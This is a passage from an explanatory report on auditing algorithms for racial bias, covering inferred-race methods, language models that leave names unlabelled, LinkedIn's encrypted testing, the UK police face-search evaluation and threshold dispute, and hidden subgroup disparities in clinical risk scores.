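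The second effect can make the measured gap larger than the true one. Suppose 500 White drivers pay an average premium of $1,000. Of 100 Black drivers, 50 live in poorer areas and pay $1,300, and 50 live in richer areas and pay $1,100, so the true gap is $200. If the program labels 20 of the Black drivers in richer areas White, the average for drivers labelled Black rises to $1,225, while the average for those labelled White barely changes, at about $1,004. The measured gap rises to $221 because the program has moved some of the Black drivers with the lowest premiums into the White group.

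*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) finds that audits that ignore errors in inferred race can underestimate racial skew in a platform's ad delivery. It proposes a correction for tests that compare pairs of ads.

Comparing several methods can help an auditor decide how far to trust the direction of a gap. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), published by the civil rights group Upturn, compared five methods using data from Uber riders who had reported their race and agreed to its use in research. The methods included a name classifier, BIFSG and a method based on the neighbourhoods where riders began and ended their trips. According to Appel and colleagues, whose report shares an author with the Uber study, the methods disagreed about the size of gaps in outcomes such as iPhone use and exposure to pollution. But for every outcome,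 at least four of the five agreed on which group had the higher figure.

Methods that use different information can also point to different causes. The trip-based method was better at detecting differences in pollution exposure, which depends on where people go. A name-based method is better suited to a case like Airbnb, where researchers found that changing only the guest's name changed hosts' rejection rates.

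### Language models that leave names unlabelled

A language model can guess race from a full name without a census table, but safety training or uncertainty may lead it to return no label. Pipal and colleagues tested three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B. Haiku labelled only half the voters, while pyethnicity, a program trained on voter files, labelled all of them. Haiku seemed the most accurate when only labelled voters were counted. Among those in the four main groups, it was correct for 89.3 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for pyethnicity.

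Haiku appeared more accurate because it left out the difficult names. On the voters both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right slightly more often, at 90.0 percent. When the researchers kept only pyethnicity's most confident labels, leaving out as many names as Haiku had, its accuracy rose to 94.1 percent.

Haiku left 75 percent of Black voters and 68 percent of White voters unlabelled, but only 29 percent of Asian and 18 percent of Hispanic voters. An estimate based on its labels would put the Black share of the sample at 9.7 percent, when the true share was 25 percent.

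Leaving some members of a group unlabelled also distorted comparisons between groups. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. Haiku answered "Unknown" mostly for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than those in the full sample. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, though they could not test this. Counting each labelled Black voter more heavily would not correct the gap, because their average age would still be too low.

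Using pyethnicity's labels for the people the language model left unlabelled nearly removed the error in the age gap. But it increased the error in the party gap from 19 points to 26, because it added more wrong labels. An auditor who uses a language model should therefore report how many people in each group it left unlabelled, and test both the labels and the final comparison on people whose race is known.

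The wording of the request also affects how many names a model labels and how accurately. In a trial on 200 voters, telling Haiku that the results were for academic research raised the share of names it labelled from 50 to 82 percent, but its accuracy on labelled names fell from 80 to 61 percent. Another wording left 99 percent of names unlabelled. In the main sample, adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, lowered the share of names labelled to 31 percent, perhaps because the request looked more like a question about a particular person.

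Language models can still add useful evidence, even when they give no label. If BISG gives someone equal probabilities of being Black or Hispanic, a missing label from Haiku raises the probability of Black to about 0.80, because Haiku gave no label for 75 percent of Black voters and only 18 percent of Hispanic voters. When Pipal and colleagues combined each model's answers with BISG in a similar way, the accuracy of the most likely label rose from 74.1 percent to between 77.9 and 79.4 percent. The combination did not improve BIRDiE's estimates of gaps. BISG and the language models both use the surname, so combining them counts that evidence twice and makes the probabilities too extreme.

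Tools trained on American voters may also work poorly elsewhere. One such program correctly labelled 74 percent of the North Carolina voters but only 56 percent of a sample of political scientists from around the world, which deliberately included many difficult names. The three language models were correct for 84 to 90 percent of the scholars they labelled. The scores for scholars measure agreement with a research assistant who judged each scholar's race from public profiles, not with the scholars' own answers.

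### How LinkedIn avoids labelling individuals

LinkedIn uses BISG to check its ranking systems for racial bias without recording a race for any member. Osoba and colleagues describe a system in which the testing team holds the race probabilities, the product team holds the rankings and outcomes, and neither team can read the other's data.

The testing team first calculates BISG probabilities from members' surnames and ZIP code areas, using 2010 census tables. It then adds the answers of members who volunteered their race, after randomly changing some of those answers so that nobody can be sure what any one person said. It also caps the probabilities so that no member's race can be inferred with near certainty.

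Next, the two teams match their records by encrypted member codes. The product team encrypts each outcome, such as whether the system wrongly recommended a candidate. The testing team can then multiply the encrypted outcomes by the probabilities and add up the products without decrypting them. Each group gets a weighted total and a total weight, such as 58 and 100. Before sending these back, the testing team multiplies both by the same random number. If the number is 7, the product team decrypts 406 and 700. The ratio is still 58 percent, but the product team can't see the original totals.

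LinkedIn also sets a minimum group size, requires legal approval and forbids certain measurements. Without these rules, someone could run the system on two nearly identical groups, subtract one result from the other and learn about the few people who are in only one of them.

The system protects privacy strongly, but its estimates can still be wrong because it uses weighting. In the lending example, it would report a gap of 9 points whether the true gap was 9 or 25. The method that Osoba and colleagues rejected also got the size of a gap wrong. They acknowledge that BISG can bias such estimates and that they still need to calibrate it for LinkedIn's members.

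LinkedIn treats a gap as evidence of bias when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. It calculates the intervals by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data, typically 1,000 times. The intervals reflect chance variation but not the error from mixing groups, which could shrink a real gap until the intervals overlap and the system passes. LinkedIn's measure of wrongly recommended candidates can also mislead. It is their share of everyone in a group, whereas a false positive rate is their share of those who should not have been recommended. If two groups contain different shares of suitable candidates, LinkedIn's measure can differ even when the false positive rates are equal.

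## Computing error rates by group: the British police face search

An auditor who recruits volunteers can ask them their ethnicity instead of estimating it. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, did this when it tested the face-search software in the Police National Database, which UK police forces share. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), includes enough detail for readers to redo much of the arithmetic, and doing so changes how to interpret several of the headline figures.

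To run a search after a crime, an officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or doorbell. Software made by Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and lists the most similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the test.

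### The volunteers and the photographs

NPL used 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. The volunteers stated their own gender and ethnicity, using the London police's codes for ethnicity.

| Self-defined ethnicity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed and other | 8 | 16 |

The 24 people in the last row count only towards the totals, so the test gives no error rate for people of mixed race. "Asian" here has its British meaning, which is mainly South Asian. NPL gives one error rate for the whole group, and that rate may not hold for Chinese or Filipino people.

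Each volunteer posed for custody-style portraits, phone pictures like those officers take on the street, and ordinary camera shots, and nearly all took selfies. This produced 3,914 photographs. NPL then added one custody-style portrait of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs from London. The database was deliberately balanced, with about 30,000 photographs for each of six combinations of ethnicity and gender.

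The software ran 3,513 "mated" searches, in which the volunteer's portrait was in the database and the software should have found it. It also ran 3,914 "non-mated" searches, for which NPL first removed the volunteer's portrait, so any face the software returned was wrong.

The photographs were easy to search with because all of them showed the face in high resolution, and NPL retook most of those that came out blurred. Staff also marked the eyes by hand in 28 pictures where the first result looked odd, as police operators can do. A frame from a security camera at night would give worse results, so the rates below are best-case figures.

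### Two rates that depend on one setting

NPL reports a true positive identification rate, the share of mated searches that return the right person, and a false positive identification rate, the share of non-mated searches that return anyone. The second is an ordinary false positive rate, except that it counts searches instead of people.

With no other restriction, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. But it returned a wrong person in every non-mated search, because some face in the database is always the closest. Operators can prevent this by setting a threshold, a similarity score below which the software returns nothing. The table shows both rates at five thresholds.

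| Threshold | True positives: White | Asian | Black | False positives: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

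At a match threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it missed about 13 percent of Black volunteers, 9 percent of White volunteers and 2 percent of Asian volunteers. At 0.8, it found almost everyone in all three groups, but the false match rates differed by group. An auditor who checked only true positives would have missed that difference and called the 0.8 setting fair.

How large the gap looks also depends on whether the auditor reports a ratio or a difference. At 0.8, the Black false positive rate is about 140 times the White rate, but the difference is 5.5 percentage points. At 0.7, the ratio falls to about four, while the difference rises to 39 percentage points. Someone who wanted to play down the problem could quote the ratio at 0.7 or the difference at 0.8, so a fair account gives the rates themselves.

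An investigator also needs to know the chance that a result is wrong, which depends on how many of the people searched for are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8. If 500 of the women are in the database, the software finds about 497 of them and returns only wrong people for about 50 of the others, so 9 percent of the searches with a result return only wrong people. If only 100 are in the database, it finds 99 and returns only wrong people for 89 of the others, which raises that share to 47 percent.

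### An average that fits almost nobody

At 0.8, the false positive rate for Black volunteers is 5.5 percent. Behind it are a rate of 9.9 percent for the 60 Black women and 0.4 percent for the 51 Black men:

(60 × 9.9 + 51 × 0.4) / 111 = 5.5

The rate for all women, 3.8 percent, also hides the high rate for Black women, because White women had a rate of only 0.1 percent. An audit by ethnicity alone or by gender alone would have understated how badly the software did on Black women. The Gender Shades study of commercial face software had shown the same problem for a different task. Among Asian volunteers, by contrast, men had a higher rate than women (5.3 percent versus 3.0 percent), though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

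The average also depends on how many women and men NPL recruited. In the arrest figures that NPL uses elsewhere in its report, women make up about 11 percent of the Black people arrested and 9 percent of the Asian people. If the volunteers had matched those proportions, the Black rate would have been 1.4 percent and the Asian rate 5.1 percent, which reverses the order of the two groups even though the software is the same. Auditors should therefore publish the rate and the number of people for every intersectional group, so that readers can combine them in the proportions that suit their question.

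### How far to trust the figures

A different sample of 60 Black women would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error measures how much a rate typically varies from one sample to another, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured rate. For Black women the standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent. For Black men it is 0.3 points, which gives a much narrower range. The two ranges are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

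The number of searches can make the estimate look more precise than it is. The 60 women supplied almost 600 photographs, and if the searches were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. It is actually more than twice that, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain people. A woman who resembles somebody in the database will probably resemble them in both her selfie and her portrait. Adding ten more women would therefore have reduced the standard error much more than adding ten more pictures of the same women.

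The White rate of 0.04 percent has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. The two numbers are equal when one person accounts for every error, and here they are consistent with a single false match in roughly 1,600 searches. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, report that the software wrongly matches Black women almost 100 times as often as White women at certain settings. They read the test correctly, but one more error among the White women would have reduced the ratio to about 50, and one fewer would have made it impossible to calculate. The evidence is strong that Black women face a much higher rate, but weak for any particular multiple.

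Testing many differences at once also makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. NPL made six main comparisons for each type of error: by gender, by ethnicity, by age, and between women and men within each ethnic group. With twelve independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 46 percent.

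NPL decided that it didn't need to correct for the number of tests. A simple correction divides 5 percent by that number, which gives a limit of about 0.4 percent. The p-values for the gap in false positives between ethnic groups and the gap between Black women and Black men are both less than 0.1 percent, well below the limit. The p-value for the gap between all women and all men is above it, at 2.5 percent, and the p-value for the differences by age is just above it, at 0.5 percent. So the correction would not have changed the main findings, though it would have weakened one of the headlines.

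NPL's definition of fairness is a harder problem. One ground on which NPL treats a system as "equitable" is that the differences between groups are not statistically significant. But a small test seldom finds significant differences, so a company could pass by recruiting fewer volunteers. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2 percent for Black women and no more than 0.4 percent for any other group. NPL found these differences too small to be significant. A test with more volunteers would be needed to establish whether the system produces more false positives for Black women at that threshold.

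### Who bears a false match

When a search of old footage returns a false match, the person wrongly matched from the custody database may become a suspect. The error does not harm the person in the footage, who may even benefit from it. The two people usually have the same ethnicity and gender, so a high error rate in searches for Black women puts other Black women at risk.

When an officer photographs someone in the street, or a live camera scans a crowd, the risk falls on a different person, because a false match leads police to whoever is in front of the camera. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police over a wrong match by live cameras. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at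 the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

The number of people in each group whom the system wrongly returns depends partly on whom the police are searching for. NPL calculated this effect at a threshold of 0.7 by weighting the searches differently. The table shows the groups of the top candidates in non-mated searches, both for an equal mix of people searched for and for a mix that follows arrest numbers.

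| Group | Equal mix: share of searches | Equal mix: share of false top candidates | Arrest mix: share of searches | Arrest mix: share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 17% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 17% | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 17% | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 17% | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 17% | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 17% | 4% | 69% | 29% |

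The share of searches that returned somebody was 34 percent with the equal mix and 13 percent with the arrest mix. In 1,000 searches, switching from the equal mix to the arrest mix would reduce the number that wrongly put a Black woman at the top of the list from about 126 to 12, and increase the number for White men from 14 to 38. NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

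That is true of the totals, but it is not reassuring. Even with the arrest mix, Black women are about 1 percent of the people searched for and 9 percent of the false top candidates, while White men are 69 percent of the people searched for and 29 percent of the false top candidates. The mix largely determines how many people from each group come up, and the software determines which groups come up more often than their share. The mix itself can also be unfair. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), citing figures that the Guardian published, notes that in 2025 ethnic minority people were 24 percent of those whom South Wales Police officers picked for face checks and about 7 percent of the local population.

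NPL's reweighting changed the mix of people searched for but kept the balanced database. The real database is about 100 times larger and surely not balanced. If custody photographs were proportional to arrest numbers, the police would hold about 190,000 pictures of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. Because a larger database contains more lookalikes, false matches at any given threshold would be more common than in the test for every group, and the rate for White men would probably rise the most. NPL's test can show that the software's error rates differ between groups, but not how large the gap is in police use.

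### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, when they received NPL's findings, more than a year before the results came out in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed what happened from documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. One document describes "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

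The fall to 14 percent does not show how many real leads the police lost. In 100 searches, the higher threshold would have removed 42 of the 56 results. These could all have included the right person, or they could all have been false, in which case the police lost no real leads and avoided unnecessary work. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about 7 percent of correct matches, though it would lose more with poor pictures. The forces could have estimated their own loss by following up a sample of results at the lower threshold and recording how many were right. The council based its case for returning to that threshold on the number of leads, which includes false matches until somebody disproves them.

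Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. A better argument for the lower threshold is that a missed match can leave a violent offender free. The strength of that argument depends on how many correct matches were lost at the higher threshold, and the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe don't include that number.

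Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell the journalists which threshold the police use. The Home Office's summary says that at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person is in the database. In NPL's results, the true positive rate was 97.4 percent at 0.85 and 99.0 percent at 0.8, so the setting is probably 0.8 or lower. The summary also says the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This understates the disparity, since Black and Asian volunteers had more than three times the false positive rate of White volunteers at every threshold from 0.7 to 0.8.

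The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes on only those that seem to match. An investigating officer then reviews the match and must look for other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office also says that these safeguards existed before the test and that the police have reissued the guidance. NPL did not test the safeguards, so its work does not measure how many false matches the operators catch, or whether they catch them equally well for each group. The operators' task is difficult because the wrong faces they see are the ones that the software picked from millions for looking most like the suspect.

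Outside bodies learned of the problem late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office's own tests had shown signs of a problem in 2022, a year after the police upgraded the software. They found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men.

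### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. It chose the algorithm in an open competition, based partly on how bidders' algorithms performed in the department's own tests. The National Physical Laboratory then ran Idemia's algorithm on the same volunteers and nearly the same database, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

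Idemia's scores run on a different scale, from about 1,000 to 19,000. The lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for two different people was 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the software found every volunteer and made no false matches, so its error rates were zero for every group.

Gaps appear when the threshold moves outside that range. Idemia and Cognitec use different scales, so a threshold of 2,010 on Idemia's can't be compared directly with 0.8 on Cognitec's. The fair way to compare the two is at settings where they make a similar number of false matches overall.

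| False positive rate | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 | Idemia at 2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly across groups, though Black women still have the highest rate. If the threshold is too high, the software misses people. At a threshold of 7,727, it found 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women, a statistically significant difference. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In its written summary, the department more accurately claims only that police can use the algorithm at settings without significant variation between groups.

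Such a setting may not exist in practice. With 19 million photographs, some pairs of strangers will probably score above 3,051, and blurred footage will push some true matches below 3,981. There could then be no threshold that avoids both errors, and police would again have to choose between missed matches and false ones. Even if pictures of 60 Black women produce no false matches, pictures of as many as 5 percent of Black women could still produce one. The new software is clearly better, but the police need to test it on real footage and the full database before they choose a threshold, and to publish the one they choose.

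In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026 and to have the software in use that year. The old algorithm seems to have still been in use after the tests were due to begin. Police inspectors were due to start work by the end of March 2026, and in November they reported that the algorithm was still more likely to flag ethnic minority people wrongly.

### How the results compare with American tests

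High false positive rates for women of African origin are not unique to Cognitec. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats this figure, which appears to come from NIST's demographics leaderboard. The leaderboard groups people by region of birth, sex and age, and does not use self-reported ethnicity.

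The ratio of 358 is much larger than the British one, but the two are not comparable because 358 sets the worst group against the best, and the more groups a test has, the further apart its extremes will be. The ratio also leaves out the error rates themselves. If the system wrongly matched one in a million pairs of Eastern European men, it would wrongly match 358 in a million pairs of West African women, or about 0.04 percent. That rate could be acceptable for an office door that compares each visitor with one stored photograph, but not for a search that makes millions of comparisons, unless the police raised the threshold and accepted more missed matches.

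The two tests' results on age seem to conflict. In the British test, volunteers aged 42 and over had the lowest false positive rate, 0.1 percent at a threshold of 0.8, while in the American one, women over 65 had the highest. The British database probably explains part of this. Three-quarters of its custody photographs show people aged 40 or under, so it contains few people of similar age for a 70-year-old volunteer to resemble. Few of the volunteers were that old either. NPL balanced its database by ethnicity and gender but not by age, so its age results reflect who gets arrested as well as how the software works.

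### What inspectors found in police stations

When the results came out, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, to examine how forces use the search. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian's account, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it, and that some did too little to corroborate possible matches. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

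These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, because the human check is the only safeguard between a false match and an arrest while a biased algorithm is in use. They do not show how often the check fails. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned by mistake. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors also found gaps in the records of who had used the search. A force is unlikely to trace a wrongful arrest to a search it did not log, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

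CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74 percent, or roughly 216,000, returned at least one possible match. The 74 percent figure does not show how many results included the right person, and it may cover other systems besides the national database, so it cannot be compared directly with the 56 percent in the police chiefs' documents.

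Two other findings affect who is at risk. Some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which NPL's test did not cover. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Because a false match identifies someone in the database, everyone in those photographs is still at risk of being wrongly matched.

The inspectorate also found that the law had not kept up with the technology. A week before its report, the government had announced plans for legislation in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The plans included an independent body with powers to monitor police use and enforce standards.

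## Dividing broad groups into smaller ones

In the British police test, the overall false positive rate for Black volunteers hid a high rate for women and a low rate for men. A category such as "Asian", which covers several populations, can hide similar differences. A program may work well for Chinese patients and badly for Indian patients, but an audit that uses only the broad label will give one rate somewhere in between.

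### How an average can look fair

Suppose a hospital uses a program to detect a disease, and 1,000 people in one broad group have it. Of these, 700 belong to a detailed group in which the program misses 10 percent of cases, and 300 belong to a smaller one in which it misses 30 percent. The false negative rate for the broad group is the weighted average of the two:

(700 × 10 + 300 × 30) / 1,000 = 16 percent

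If the program also misses 16 percent of cases in another broad group, an audit by broad group finds no gap. But the program still misses cases in the smaller detailed group three times as often as in the larger one, and nearly twice as often as in the other broad group.

The weights are shares of the people who have the disease, which can differ greatly from shares of all patients. If the 700 cases came from 7,000 patients and the 300 from 1,000, the smaller group would be one-eighth of the patients but 30 percent of the cases. For the false positive rate, the weights are shares of healthy people, and the smaller group would be only 700 of the 7,000 healthy people, or 10 percent. A high false positive rate in that group would be even harder to see in the overall rate.

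As in the police test, the average depends on the mix of people. At a hospital where the smaller group accounted for 700 of the 1,000 cases, the same program would miss 24 percent of them, and an auditor might wrongly blame the staff or the equipment.

### Twenty-six groups in a Boston emergency department

Most American health records classify race and ethnicity only in broad groups. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used more detailed data from 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients could describe themselves as "Asian" or choose a more specific answer such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers compared four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and 26 detailed ones.

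The researchers treated patients who gave only a broad answer as a separate detailed group. These patients accounted for 92 percent of visits by White patients and 83 percent of visits by Black patients, but only 39 percent of visits by Asian patients and 9 percent of visits by Hispanic patients. The data therefore show much more about differences among Hispanic patients than among White patients.

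The study covered three outcomes: hospital admission (about 45 percent of visits), death in hospital or a need for intensive care within 12 hours (about 6 percent), and a return within 72 hours of leaving (about 3 percent). Movva and colleagues tested five risk scores. Two, NEWS and CART, are established scores that doctors calculate from age and vital signs such as heart rate. The researchers trained the other three, one for each outcome, on 64 pieces of patient information that did not include race.

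They used four metrics: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and two measures of how well a score ranks patients, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, across all thresholds. It tends to be higher in groups where the outcome is common, even if the score is no better at distinguishing patients with the outcome from those without it.

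Three outcomes, four metrics and four broad groups give 48 combinations. In 34 of them, the trained models performed significantly better or worse for at least one detailed group than for its broad group, after a correction for 312 comparisons. This was true of all 12 combinations that used the false positive rate. Measured by AUPRC, the admission model performed worse for Mexican and Colombian patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients.

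The differences within broad groups were often larger than the differences between them. For each outcome and metric, the researchers compared the standard deviation across the four broad groups with the standard deviation across the detailed groups inside each broad group, averaged over the four. The variation within broad groups was larger in 9 of 12 cases, and in some it was more than twice as large. Small groups vary more by chance, which could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the comparison after reducing the broad groups to the average size of the detailed ones. The same 9 cases still showed more variation within broad groups. The calculation gives 250 Cuban patients the same weight as 4,169 Puerto Ricans, so it measures how much groups differ but not how many patients the differences affect.

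The significance tests for the trained models probably count too many differences as significant. The researchers split the data at random 1,000 times and tested each model on 70 percent of the patients. Any two test sets shared most of their patients, so the results varied less than they would between fresh samples. I roughly calculate that the intervals are about a third too narrow. For NEWS and CART, the researchers used random resamples like LinkedIn's, which avoid this problem. At least one detailed group still differed from its broad group in 22 of the 48 combinations for NEWS and 32 for CART. The main finding therefore holds, although the count of 34 for the trained models may be too high.

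### Why the errors differed

For hospital admission and critical illness, none of the four metrics was significantly correlated with the size of the detailed group, so a lack of training data explained little. The frequency of the outcome in each group mattered more, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.88 for AUPRC and the two error rates. For example, the hospital admits Brazilian patients less often than White patients as a whole, and they tend to get lower scores. With one threshold for everyone, a larger share of the Brazilians who need admission fall below it, so the model makes more false negatives and fewer false positives for this group.

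Such a gap can arise even when every score is right, as in the clinic example, where calibrated scores gave unequal error rates, so Movva and colleagues also tested calibration. In 8 of 12 combinations of broad group and outcome, at least one detailed group had a significantly different calibration error from its broad group. This evidence is weaker than it seems because their measure ignores the direction of each error, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. In a group as small as the Cuban one, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 4 percentage points on the admission model, while the measured error for the whole dataset was 2.5 points.

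Comparing two regressions gives better evidence that the scores suit some groups poorly. One gave each piece of information the same weight for every detailed group within a broad group, and the other let the weights differ. The second fitted significantly better for admission and critical illness in all four broad groups. In three of them, the weight for the severity rating that nurses give patients on arrival, from 1 to 5, differed between detailed groups when the outcome was death or intensive care. If nurses rated everyone by the same standard of risk, that weight should be about the same across groups, so the ratings themselves may be part of the problem.

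Patients in different detailed groups also arrived with different illnesses. Hypothyroidism was 2.9 times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. Black patients who called themselves African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean had fewer recorded illnesses than those who gave only the broad answer, perhaps because more of the first group were immigrants, who are often healthier.

All the data come from one hospital, so the results for particular groups may not hold elsewhere. The results also depend on how the researchers assigned detailed groups to broad ones. They followed census guidelines and counted Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White, which some scholars dispute. Moving Brazilians to the Hispanic group would change the averages of both groups without changing any patient's score.

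### Chest X-rays and heart disease

Software that reads chest X-rays underdiagnoses a patient when it reports no finding in someone who is ill. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found that this happened more often to Black and Hispanic patients than to other groups. *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities* (Bachina et al., Radiology, 2023) reported that broad labels also hide differences in underdiagnosis between the smaller groups within them.

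The largest recent studies of detailed groups concern heart disease. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 542,848 members of a Southern California health system. The table shows predicted risk divided by the observed rate, so a figure above 1 means the equation overestimated risk.

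| Group | Adults | Base equation | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Asian | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

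The full equation adds two laboratory tests and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Its figure is close to perfect for Asian adults as a whole, at 0.96, but only 0.84 for South Asians (interval 0.76 to 0.93). If the shortfall is the same at every level of risk, South Asians whom the equation gives a 10 percent risk face about 12 percent, and some may miss preventive treatment. The full equation corrected the Asian average by predicting lower risks for every group, but it hardly reduced the differences between groups. The Korean figure fell only from 1.34 times the Southeast Asian figure with the base equation to 1.29 times with the full one.

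Pacific Islanders have the lowest figure in both columns. Researchers have often merged them with Asians, as the 1977 federal list did. In these data they would make up 6.5 percent of the merged group, too few to move its average much.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using 361,778 patients in Northern California, describing the differences within the Asian and Hispanic groups as small. Its main measure of calibration was a slope, which shows how fast observed risk rises with predicted risk and should be 1. Indian patients had a slope of 0.99, the best of any Asian group. But in every Asian group for which the study gives a separate ratio of predicted to observed cases, the equations predicted at least 23 percent more cardiovascular disease than occurred. Among Chinese patients, they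 predicted 54 percent more. Predictions can have a slope of 1 and still be too high by the same amount at every level of risk, so an auditor should report the ratio as well. Some of the excess probably arises because the study compared ten-year predictions with events over an average follow-up of about eight years.

A risk equation can be recalibrated for each group when enough local data exist. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested risk equations in Singapore and found that an American one overestimated risk for Chinese and Malay adults. Recalibration improved its predictions, but some errors remained when it was tested on a second set of residents.

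### What smaller groups cost

Splitting a group leaves fewer people behind each rate. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a rate p, measured on n people, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the hospital program example, a false negative rate of 30 percent measured on 300 cases has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. With 50 cases, the margin is about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

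Even a large dataset can contain few true cases from a small group. The Boston data include 779 visits by Cuban patients. If these patients became critically ill as often as other patients, there would be about 47 cases, and a 30 percent false negative rate would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points. For return visits, there would be about 23 cases and a margin of 19 points.

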